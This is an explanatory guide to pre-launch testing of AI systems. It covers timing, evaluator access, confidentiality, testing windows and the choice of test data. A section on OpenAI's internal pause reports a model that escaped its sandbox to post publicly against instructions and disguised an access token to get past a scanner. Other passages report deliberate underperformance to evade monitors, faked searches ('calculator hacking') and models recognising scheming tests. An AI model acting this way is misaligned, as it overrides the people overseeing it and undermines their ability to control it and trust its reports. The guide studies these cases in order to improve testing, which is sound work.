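# When, where and on what data to test an AI system before launch

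## What pre-launch testing is, and the three choices behind it

Pre-launch testing means examining an AI system before its developer first releases it to people outside the company. Testers give the system questions, tasks and staged situations, observe what it does, and report to whoever decides whether to release it, delay it or send it back for changes. "Launch" means that first release, whether to a few selected customers or to the general public.

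Most writing on pre-launch testing concerns large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to produce text of their own. With suitable software around them, they can also write programs, search the web or operate a computer. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable ones, called "frontier" models. But a bank or hospital that buys access to such a model and builds an assistant on it must make its own launch decision, and it faces much the same choices with fewer staff.

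### What testers look for

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers try hard to get it to perform well. A bank may test whether a model reads a loan agreement correctly. A frontier developer also has to test for abilities it would prefer the model to lack. The AI Security Institute, a British government testing body, lists examples in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year: help with chemical and biological weapons, attacks on computer systems, and long sequences of independent action that might limit human oversight.

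The institute's methods differ in how much work they take. The one that takes the least is a set of questions whose answers a second model marks, using a marking scheme from human experts, after staff have checked its marks against the experts' own. To measure hacking skill, staff hide a piece of text (the "flag") in a target computer system and give the model tools to find it. The model succeeds if it returns the flag, so the marking requires no judgement. Specialists also spend time questioning the model directly. In an uplift study, researchers compare people who do a task with the model's help against people who have only existing tools such as internet search. This method comes closest to measuring whether the model makes a practical difference, but it is slow, so it can cover only a few areas.

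Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to stop people from misusing a capability. Developers build some of them into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. The others are mainly filters, which are separate programs that screen the user's input and the model's output. Testers examine safeguards by attacking them, for instance by disguising a forbidden request as an innocent one to see whether it gets through.

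Testing also covers behaviour, meaning what the system does when it has some latitude, such as whether it lies or does things nobody assigned to it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes capability and behaviour tests, along with evaluations that examine the company's safety protocols rather than the AI.

Developers usually test capabilities before safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a process in which an internal team checks whether a model has crossed a threshold for severe harm, such as giving substantial help with building a weapon of mass destruction. If it has, the developer applies safeguards, measures how well they work and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the team misses a dangerous ability, nothing in this process prompts it to check the safeguards.

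Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described pre-launch testing to NPR as a loop of testing, fixes and more testing before the developer decides whether to release the system.

### The model and the launched system

The model is the trained network, which consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs them. The launched system is the model plus everything the developer adds to it. These additions include the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before a conversation starts), filters, tools such as web search or a database connection, and scaffolding (code that gives the model its task step by step and passes back the results of its actions).

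Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that scaffolding can significantly change a system's performance even when the underlying model stays the same. They also describe a case in which a model fails to answer a dangerous question, and the evaluator cannot tell whether it lacked the knowledge or had an instruction in its system prompt not to answer. Seeing the system prompt helps the evaluator find out which.

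So a test of the bare model doesn't measure the filters, and testers who see only the finished product may wrongly conclude that the model lacks an ability when a filter is blocking it. This is why the AI Security Institute asks developers for two versions, the one they intend to launch and a safeguards-off version, without refusal training or filters, which gives a better idea of the most the model can do. Developers also frequently give US government testers models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from NIST, the US standards agency.

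### From training to launch

Developers build a model gradually. During training they save copies of it, called checkpoints, and later rounds of training add refusals and a conversational manner. When a checkpoint looks useful, the company's own staff may start using it to write code or analyse data. This is internal deployment, and it often begins before anyone outside the company has access to the model. Selected partners usually get access next, and then the public, though a developer can skip a stage or stop at one. In September 2026, Anthropic described its Claude Mythos 5.1 as available only to a set of US organisations, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. By the definition above, that model had launched, even though the public could not use it.

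Testers can examine the model at any of these points, but it may keep changing afterwards, so customers may receive a different checkpoint from the one tested. The model can also change after launch. The AI Security Institute lists new tools, extra training for a specialist field, and the ability to take in longer texts as changes that may warrant another round of tests.

### Three choices, and a hospital

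Anyone planning a test must choose when in this sequence to run it, where to run it and who will do so, and how sensitive the data will be. The company that built or will launch the system can test it in-house or bring in an outside evaluator, private or governmental. The test data can be non-confidential, such as public question sets and made-up examples whose disclosure would harm nobody, or sensitive, such as customer records or hazardous technical knowledge. Most often, the developer's own staff test the system on non-confidential data shortly before release.

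Suppose a hospital wants to offer patients an AI assistant that explains their discharge letters and medicines. Two weeks before launch, the hospital's IT staff invent 300 patient records, ask the assistant one question about each, and get a correct answer every time.

That is a good result, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. One reason is that an assistant that errs on one record in a hundred would still get through 300 without a mistake about one time in twenty.

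The timing of the test is also a problem. In the two weeks left before launch, the supplier updates the underlying model and the hospital connects the assistant to its appointments system, so the perfect score is for a version that no patient will ever use. Testing on the last day would avoid this problem but leave no time to fix whatever the staff found.

The choice of tester also matters. The people who wrote the assistant's instructions wrote the test questions too, so any situation they overlooked when building it, such as a patient asking whether to double up after a missed dose, is probably missing from the test. They also ran everything on a test server, without the live records or the impatient people who will use the assistant after launch. A patients' group that wanted to check the score would have only the hospital's word for it.

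Invented records tend to lack the contradictory medication lists, ward-specific abbreviations and badly scanned letters found in real ones, so the staff have learned only how the assistant copes with the kinds of record they thought to invent. They can, however, send those records to the supplier or publish them without harming anyone. Real records would make the test more informative, but patient confidentiality would restrict who could run it and on whose machines. The three choices are therefore hard to make separately, because fewer people and places can usually handle more realistic data.

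### Wrong results, and how far a tester can see in

Tests of this kind can be wrong in two ways. Charnock and colleagues define a false negative as a case where a dangerous capability exists but remains undetected, and a false positive as one where evaluators overestimate a model's dangerous capabilities. As in medicine, "positive" means that the test found the problem it was looking for. The terms also apply to other faults. If the hospital's test finds no problems but the assistant does mislead people about missed doses, the result is a false negative. A false negative can lead a developer to launch something it would otherwise have held back, while a false positive can delay or restrict a harmless product.

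The AI Security Institute explains that an evaluator who hasn't found the right prompts or tools will underestimate what a determined user could get out of the model. An evaluator who refines the prompts on the same tasks used for scoring will overestimate it, so the institute keeps its practice tasks separate from its test tasks.

Much also depends on the evaluator's access to the model. With black-box access, the evaluator can only query the model and read its output, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access also exposes some of the internals. The evaluator might see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment, or train the model further on examples they choose. With white-box access, the evaluator can inspect and modify everything, including the internal signals that pass through the network and the calculations by which training adjusts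 it.

The evaluator's level of access affects the error rate. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts. A black-box evaluator who tries 1,000 times has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. A grey-box evaluator, who can read the model's probabilities, can calculate how likely that reply is without waiting for it to appear, but only if the evaluator has thought of it. A white-box evaluator can also alter the model's internal states to see whether hidden abilities surface.

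The depth of an evaluator's access is separate from which version of the model they get. Charnock and colleagues classify testing a version with its safeguards off as black-box access if the evaluator can still only send prompts and read the outputs. They also give the developers' reason for caution, which is fair. An outsider can use the output probabilities alone to reconstruct details of a model's size and design that its developer regards as trade secrets.

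### The confidentiality dilemma

The evaluator also has reasons to keep its test questions secret. If the questions end up in the data developers use to train later models, those models will score better without being more capable, a problem called contamination. Some questions, such as those about pathogens, may be hazardous in themselves.

In an ordinary outside test, the evaluator sends these questions through the developer's application programming interface (API), the channel by which other people's software reaches a model on the developer's machines. The questions arrive there in readable form. The developer could instead hand over the model's weights, which would let the evaluator run the test on its own machines without disclosing anything. But the weights represent a huge investment and could be dangerous in the wrong hands. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues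 (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights in order to keep a test secret. So unless a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it, either the evaluator has to reveal its questions or the developer has to hand over the weights.

So far, developers and outside evaluators have mostly relied on promises. Google DeepMind (2026) says that contracts and zero-logging rules, under which the developer agrees to keep no record of the questions, have long kept outside test prompts confidential. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, don't dispute this record, but they stress that such arrangements depend on trust and that questions could leak into training data by accident. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) goes further, arguing that current methods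 are particularly poor at preserving the evaluator's privacy. That seems right, because the evaluator usually has to send its questions to the developer, who keeps the model's weights in-house. Some groups have begun to try secure enclaves, which are processor environments with hardware-encrypted memory, to protect both sides' secrets.

### Who does the testing

Developers routinely test their own models in-house. Few outside organisations do this work, only a few dozen worldwide according to an estimate quoted by NPR. FAR.AI's page for its *AViD Workshop 2026* names METR, Apollo and SecureBio as external evaluators. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and SecureBio, which concentrates on biological risks, are both non-profits. Commercial firms have also started to enter the field. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting company Accenture would work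 inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests many frontier models before release under voluntary arrangements with their developers. Its access can depend on another government. Mint reported that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 not to share their newest models with the institute until US agencies had tested them. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the White House had dropped the request by 11 October.

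The American counterpart is part of NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It too started in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name on most of its work. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its newest name and says its remit includes leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. In May 2026 the center signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had already renegotiated theirs. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's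 budget, and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

These American agreements are also voluntary. NPR found in September 2026 that no law anywhere required developers to undergo outside evaluation, so developers decide who gets access and how long before launch they get it.

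## Deciding when to test

Developers that set their own test dates also determine how much the results can affect the system. If a worrying result arrives halfway through training, the company can still change how it builds the model. If the same result arrives just before launch, the company can only postpone, rush to add a filter or launch anyway.

### What each stage leaves open

Testing during training gives the developer the most options. If an unfinished model is becoming good at breaking into computers, the developer can alter the training data, strengthen its own security before the model improves further, or stop training. The AI Security Institute suggests testing when a model in training passes the previous best scores on general benchmarks. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to choose "trigger points", such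 as reaching a certain amount of training computation or giving more users access, and to run light tests at each one.

OpenAI acted on early evidence of this kind in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. This evidence and a recent security incident led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards at every stage of training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that many Astra workloads stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to better protected environments. A test in the last week before launch would have come too late to protect that work.

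Before internal deployment, the developer can still decide which staff get the model, which machines and passwords it can access, and who monitors it. But the weights already exist by then, and a thief can steal them even if nobody is using the model.

Many models go next to selected partners, which already counts as the launch. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on real uses of that model before its general release. If the developer tests before this stage, it can use the results to decide whether to release the model to partners, which ones should get it, and with what safeguards. Once partners have the model, the developer learns from real use and can still withdraw it from them more easily than from the public. A company that schedules its tests around the public release date may finish them after partners have started using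 the model.

Just before public release, the model's underlying abilities are mostly fixed. The developer can still add refusals and filters, remove a tool, limit access to its partners, or postpone the release.

After launch, a developer can add monitoring, repair the safeguards or withdraw the model, but it can't undo what users have already done with the model. If it has published the weights, it can't withdraw them either. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors all outside use in which the model operates tools for misaligned behaviour (actions that go against what the developer or user wants), which takes significant computing power. OpenAI also found that when it pushed the model to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. Testers at any of the earlier stages could miss an ability hidden this way.

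### Harm before launch

METR makes the best-known case for testing earlier. Testing before release suits products whose main danger is to the customer, such as cars and children's toys, because they can't hurt customers until they are released. METR argues that a powerful AI model is different because it can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Someone may steal it, or employees may misuse it for their own ends while nobody outside the company knows it exists. The model may also pursue goals nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to machines the company doesn't control.

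METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, at a minimum, and to forecast a model's capabilities before training it. It considers the later tests probably necessary too. AI Lab Watch, a blog on developers' safety practices, also calls for some tests during training and before internal deployment, partly because companies may use their models to develop more AI.

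Of these dangers, an earlier test helps most with the model's own actions, since testers may see the behaviour itself, although METR warns that a model could misbehave even during training. For misuse by staff, a test shows the company what to watch for. A test can't prevent theft, but it can show the company that it needs better security, which is most useful to know before the weights exist. METR points out that training is much harder to reverse than use, because a company can shut off public access or tell its staff to stop using the model but still has a model that someone could steal.

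The usual objection to testing early is that checkpoints are unstable. The developer is still training the model, so findings about one checkpoint may no longer apply by the time the evaluator has written them up. An unfinished model may also follow instructions badly and score below its real ability, and evaluators can't attack safeguards that the developer hasn't added yet. Charnock and colleagues warn that even late in development, a model may change so much over 20 business days that the version evaluators receive is too different from the one customers get.

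This is a good argument against relying on early tests to judge the finished product. It is a weaker objection to METR's case, which concerns what staff, thieves or the model itself could do now. For that purpose, a result only has to hold until staff receive the next checkpoint. But staff may receive many checkpoints, and no company can spend a month studying each. So a company has to make its early tests quick and cheap enough to repeat, and keep the slow, expensive ones for a version close to launch or a checkpoint with alarming early results.

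### OpenAI's internal pause

A case that OpenAI disclosed on 20 July 2026 is relevant to both sides of this argument. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave staff limited, monitored use of the model, and during that use it did things that the company's existing evaluations had not caught.

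In one incident, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. After an hour, the model found a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

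In another case the model searched for other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been set. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, which works much like a password. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never saw the whole token. It said openly, in its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

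OpenAI paused access. It built new evaluations from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks. OpenAI is reporting on its own repairs and gives no catch rate. The model also did not always attempt the same misconduct in the replays.

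OpenAI takes the episode as support for releasing models in small, monitored steps, because no fixed set of tests can cover everything. The episode also supports METR's warning, since the model's unauthorised post reached outsiders while only staff were using the model. But running the same tests earlier would not have helped much. According to OpenAI, evaluations meant for shorter-running models may miss what a long-running model does, so the tests had to change. The damage was limited because the model had few users, someone was watching, and the company could switch it off.

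### How long outside evaluators have had

The evaluators' dates are harder to find. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by Michael Chen, collects published figures for models up to April 2026. Chen used an AI model for the research, then spot-checked and corrected the results. He lists only models with a published date or duration. The table gives a selection.

| Model and launch | Outside evaluator | Reported time |
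|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | about 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, 3 weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AI Security Institute, Apollo | less than 1 week |
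| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These windows have not grown steadily longer. GPT-5 had the longest among recent models, and the two models from 2026 are back to about a week or less. Access before launch used to be rarer, however. After METR's work on GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, AI Lab Watch could find only one recent case of a developer giving an outside evaluator such access.

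Testing windows of similar length can also leave different amounts of time to act on the findings. The AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 only seven days before launch, so any findings came in the last few days. SecureBio had about as long with GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April, but finished two weeks before OpenAI published the system card, which left time to fix problems.

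A model probably needs less new study if somebody has properly studied a more capable one and the two do not differ in some other important way. A developer could argue for a short test of a model like Claude Opus 5 on these grounds. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was better at cyber tasks than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but worse than Mythos 5, which it had already assessed. The AI Security Institute still tested Opus 5 on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks.

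### The 20-business-day rule

The usual standard for these windows comes from the European Commission's code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The code concerns "systemic risks", meaning very large-scale harms, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over a model.

Signatories to the European Commission's code promise their evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt, debug, run and analyse their tests, as appropriate for the risk and for how new the method is. The code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable period for most of these risks and test methods. This is looser than a firm minimum, although people often describe it as one, as Charnock and colleagues do at one point. A company could defend a shorter period for an unusually simple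 case, but three working days for a new frontier model would be hard to reconcile with the code. The same standard applies to the company's own testers and to outsiders.

A company may skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually one that has already been through the full assessment. To qualify, the company must foresee no materially different route to harm, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks apart from negligible or harmless gains, and there must be no known difference in design, tools or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk materially. The second is when the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

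The company must finish its full assessment before it puts the model on the market, but it may send the complete report to the EU's AI Office up to 15 business days after launch. To get this extension, it must supply an interim version, and the office must believe the company is acting in good faith.

By this standard, most of the testing windows in the table are short. METR's work on GPT-5 took about 15 business days, and METR first got access four weeks (20 business days) before release. Several of the other tests took place before the Commission published its code in July 2025, but the two from 2026 came after it.

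### What a short window costs

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious problems. They can run public benchmarks and try known tricks for getting round the safeguards. They usually can't design a new test, adapt an old one to an unfamiliar ability, build scaffolding for the model, or repeat a test that went wrong. Repeating tests is important because a model scores zero on a task if a program crashes halfway through, and only an evaluator with time to read the record and run the task again will learn that the score doesn't reflect the model's ability.

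Elicitation (the search for prompts, tools and extra training that bring out the most a model can do) also gets worse, so the score is more likely to understate the model's ability.

Apollo declined part of the work on Claude Opus 4.6 for lack of time. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, with the launch set for 5 February. By Chen's account, Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. This was more useful than a weak all-clear because readers could at least see that the assessment was missing.

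The AI Security Institute plans to follow a surprising result at one level of testing with tests at the next, deeper level, but its own timings suggest that a week is too short for this. Its lightest, automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including the time staff need to check and report the results. Tests with more manual work take another one to two weeks, and the deepest can take several weeks.

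Short windows also limit how rare a failure the testers can rule out, and the size of this effect is easy to work out. Suppose that a system fails in a fraction p of its runs, where a run is one complete attempt at a task and a failure is whatever the testers are worried about, such as leaving the sandbox. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent:

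(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. The result, 3/n, is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, which means that if the true rate were higher, testers would have seen at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time.

If testers can run 30 long tasks a day, five days give them 150 runs, and if none fails, they can claim a failure rate under 2 percent. Twenty days give 600 runs, which with no failures support a claim of under 0.5 percent. At the same pace, the three working days that the AI Security Institute had with Claude Opus 4.6 would support only a claim of under 3.3 percent. If the launched system handles 10,000 such tasks a day, a failure rate just below 2 percent means nearly 200 failures a day, compared with nearly 50 at just below 0.5 percent.

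More computers can make up for some of the missing days. For short questions that a program can mark, testers may get through thousands of runs in an afternoon, so a short schedule hardly limits them. Repetition helps less if the runs are not independent. Running the same ten tasks 15 times each also gives 150 runs, but it mostly shows how the system handles those ten tasks. The bound also covers only the conditions that the testers tried. OpenAI could have run its older, shorter evaluations many more times without learning what its model would do after an hour of being blocked.

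### Checkpoint drift and retesting

The system often changes during the test, although everything above assumes that it stays the same. Checkpoint drift is the growing difference between the version that testers examined and the one the developer is about to launch. Among the evaluations in the table, METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, the AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5.

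Drift can cancel the benefit of a long testing window. Suppose an evaluator has 20 days, and the developer replaces the model with a newly trained version on the fifteenth. If the change could affect the failure in question, only the last five days of runs count as evidence about the launched system, and a record with no failures again supports a failure rate of "under 2 percent". The earlier runs still help the evaluator find bugs and decide where to look.

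A developer can't retest everything after every edit and still launch, so it needs a rule for when to retest. Under the code, signatories must update their assessment after a material change in what the model can do, how it tends to behave or what it has access to. The European Commission gives further training, additional tools and more computation per answer as examples. A company that makes such a change deliberately and plans to release the changed model must finish the new assessment first. The AI Security Institute also sees a reason to retest when someone outside the company publishes a new way to get round safeguards or better software for running models as agents. The model hasn't changed, but old results may no longer show what people can do with it.

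A workable rule is to match the retest to the change. After new refusal training, testers attack the safeguards again and check that the system still answers ordinary questions. After adding a tool, they write new tests of how the system uses it, since the system had no chance to misuse that tool in the old tests. For an edit that looks trivial, they can run a small fixed set of tasks on the old and new versions. If the scores differ by more than they do between two runs of the same version, the edit wasn't trivial and testers run the full set. It helps to agree on this rule before there is pressure to launch.

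### What delay costs

Developers have fair reasons not to give testers all the time they want. Charnock and colleagues note that a longer outside evaluation takes more staff time from both the developer and the evaluator, and may delay the release. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic said that its work with METR had required significant science and engineering support. The blog says it is unclear why an evaluator who needs only ordinary API access would require such support, but accepts that earlier access makes leaks about unreleased products more likely.

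Delaying a release for testing can also harm users, who keep using the old model in the meantime, because it may make more mistakes or have weaker safeguards. And if staff already have the new model, postponing the public release does nothing about the dangers that METR describes, so the period when the company is most exposed may be unchanged.

The gain from each extra day of testing also shrinks. At 30 clean runs a day, going from five days to 20 lowers the upper bound on the failure rate from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. Another 20 days lower it only to 0.25 percent. That last reduction may be worth a month's delay if one failure could cause deaths or release something nobody can recall, but it is hardly worth it if a failure means a badly formatted invoice. Starting earlier is usually easier than launching later, because evaluators can find people, write tests and practise on an older model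 while the developer is still training the new one.

### A calendar, counted back from launch

The calendar below is for a new frontier model with a full outside evaluation, and it counts back from the day the first partner gets access.

| Weeks before launch | Work | What the results can still change |
|---|---|---|
| 13 to 10 | Find outside evaluators and agree terms. Write new tests and try them on an older model. | The choice of tests and testers |
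| 9 | Run light automated tests. Check that the evaluators' access works. | Which areas get deeper testing |
| 8 to 5 | Give outside evaluators 20 business days with a near-final version. Run the slower in-house tests alongside. | Training, safeguards, launch date |
| 4 to 3 | Fix what they found, then freeze the system. | Details of the launched version |
| 2 | Repeat the most important tests on the frozen version. | Whether to launch |
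| 1 | Decide, with a few days in reserve. | Whether to launch, and to whom |

The first four weeks are set aside for finding evaluators because the code's example of an early search is a public call open for 20 business days. A company with a standing agreement with evaluators can skip most of those weeks. A 30-day window for US government testers would have to open in week 9 to close at the same time as the other outside tests.

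The table has no row for tests before internal deployment, because their date depends on when staff get the model, which may be months earlier. Each time a markedly more capable checkpoint is ready for staff, the developer should first run the cheap tests for dangerous abilities and some long tasks under close watch. It can then give access to a small group of staff, with a way to cut it off. After launching to partners, the company should use what it learns from them in another round of tests before the public gets the system, particularly if the system has changed.

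Plans like this usually slip. If the near-final version arrives two weeks late, the launch should also move by two weeks. Taking the time out of the evaluators' window instead would cut it to ten business days and, at 30 runs a day, raise the lowest failure rate they could rule out from 0.5 to 1 percent. A late change to the system prompt may need only a day of repeated behaviour tests. New training or a new tool means going back to week 2, or earlier if it adds an ability that nobody has tested.

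The hospital with the discharge-letter assistant could manage with four weeks. It could spend one week collecting questions from ward staff and patients, one testing, one fixing problems, and one repeating the test on the version that patients will use. The repeat test's results will only apply at launch if the supplier does not change the underlying model before then. Before signing, the hospital should make sure the contract requires this, along with warning of later updates.

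## Deciding what data to test on

Whoever plans a test has to choose the data early so that it is ready in time. A hospital's staff can invent patient records in an afternoon, but getting permission to use real ones may take longer than the test itself. The choice of data also limits which faults the test can find.

### From public questions to classified material

The table ranks six kinds of test data from least to most sensitive. Synthetic examples are generated by a program, often another language model. De-identified records are real records stripped of names, account numbers and other identifying details. A reserved test set consists of questions the owner keeps unpublished so that nobody can train or tune a model on them.

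| Data | What it can show | What protection costs | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | How a model compares with others on standard tasks | Nothing | Anyone |
| Invented or synthetic examples | How the system handles situations the testers thought of | Almost nothing | Anyone |
| De-identified records | How it handles real wording, mistakes and odd combinations | Staff time to remove identities and check the result, plus some access control | The organisation that collected them and partners it approves |
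| Reserved test sets | Whether a good score comes from ability or from memory | Secure storage, and new questions when old ones leak | The evaluator, and ideally nobody at the developer |
| Real personal or customer records | How it handles complete records and real access rights | Legal review, restricted machines, access logs, deletion afterwards | Staff with a right to see them, and suppliers under contract |
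| Hazardous or classified material | Whether the model supplies knowledge that could cause mass harm | Vetted staff and isolated machines, sometimes in special buildings | Vetted specialists, with a security clearance if the material is classified |

The order is only approximate. If a reserved maths question leaks, nobody gets hurt, but the question becomes useless as a test. A de-identified record of a rare disease in a small town may still point to one patient, so it needs more protection than the maths question.

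Testers can sometimes take the system to the data. Trask and colleagues cite MedPerf, a platform from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons for testing medical AI on private data that never leaves the institution holding it.

### Why companies begin with non-confidential data

Privacy law and contracts can both restrict testing on real data. In Europe and many other places, an organisation needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, and a patient who gave a hospital information for treatment has not necessarily agreed to its use in software testing. A bank's contracts with business customers may promise to use their records only to run their accounts, and sending those records to a model supplier may break that promise.

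The other reason is that an untested system may leak whatever it receives. It might show one patient's details to another, copy them into a log, or send them to an outside tool. If OpenAI's long-running model had been working on customer files when it posted its results on GitHub, the incident would have been much worse. Early tests are the most likely to go wrong, so it makes sense to run them on data that would do no harm if it leaked.

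### What invented records leave out

The hospital's assistant answered correctly on all 300 invented records. If 2 percent of the hospital's real discharge letters contained two conflicting medication lists, one from the family doctor and one from the ward, and the assistant picked the wrong dose in half of these cases, it would mislead one patient in a hundred. A test on 300 real letters would have about a 95 percent chance of exposing this fault, but a test on even 3,000 invented records would miss it if the staff never thought to include a record with two conflicting lists.

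The assistant must show patients only their own letters, and testers can't check this from an account that is allowed to see every record. Staff can test part of it with invented data by creating two fictitious patients, logging in as one, and trying to get the other's letter, for instance by claiming to be a relative. But this won't uncover errors in the hospital's real permissions, such as a former employee's account that still works or two patients with the same record number.

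Dangerous knowledge is even harder to test because a question set that is safe to share has to leave out the details that would make an answer dangerous. Testers can ask about general laboratory methods, but not about the hardest steps in making a weapon. A poor result on the general questions is fairly reassuring, but after a good one testers still don't know whether the model could help with the hard steps. Only people who are allowed to handle hazardous material can find out. Invented examples are more useful for testing filters. Anthropic, for example, used synthetic prompts to test a filter designed to detect questions about nuclear weapons.

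Outsiders seldom see a system pass tests on invented records and fail on real ones. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, note that companies often test their applications on user data but, because of privacy concerns, do not usually release those data sets. In the nearest well-documented case, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 without noticing that the model would use its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. OpenAI later named this "calculator hacking". Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found afterwards that a test on earlier real conversations would have exposed the behaviour before launch.

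This case differs somewhat from the hospital example, because OpenAI may have missed the habit for lack of a test rather than because its test material was artificial. But testing on real conversations helps here too, because it can produce faults that nobody has imagined beforehand. OpenAI also has models search old ChatGPT conversations for users who become more upset or discouraged as the conversation goes on, which can point to a failure even when nobody has complained.

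Artificial tests can also be easy for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the same model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 percent of records from six kinds of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

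A model that can recognize a test when asked doesn't necessarily consider whether it is being tested while it works. In the capability tests, GPT-5.2 never mentioned in its written reasoning that it was undergoing a safety test. It mentioned this 26.8 percent of the time in tests of whether it would scheme against its overseers, compared with 0.018 percent in real use. Results from the scheming tests are therefore the least certain to carry over to real users.

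### How contamination happens

Public benchmarks have a further weakness, contamination, which usually happens in steps:

1. Researchers publish a benchmark with its answers so that others can use it.
2. Other people copy the questions into code repositories, articles and translations.
3. A developer collects text from the web to train a model and picks up some of these copies. It may filter out exact matches but miss questions in different words or another language.
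4. Training adjusts the model to predict the next word in all this text, including the answers.
5. When a tester asks one of these questions, the model can reproduce the answer from memory, and the tester counts it as a success.

Many benchmarks have one set of questions for training and another for testing. Developers may legitimately train on the training set, although comparisons are unfair if they don't disclose that they did. If they train on the test set, the score no longer measures how the model handles new questions.

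Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, looked for both kinds of exposure in 31 models, using school-level maths problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. They cut each problem and its solution at five places and checked whether the model could reproduce the next few words or word fragments exactly, then repeated the test with reworded versions. In their worked example, a model continues the original text correctly 38 percent of the time but the reworded text only 22 percent of the time, a relative loss of 44 percent. If the loss is much bigger on the benchmark's training questions than on its test questions, the model has probably trained on the training questions.

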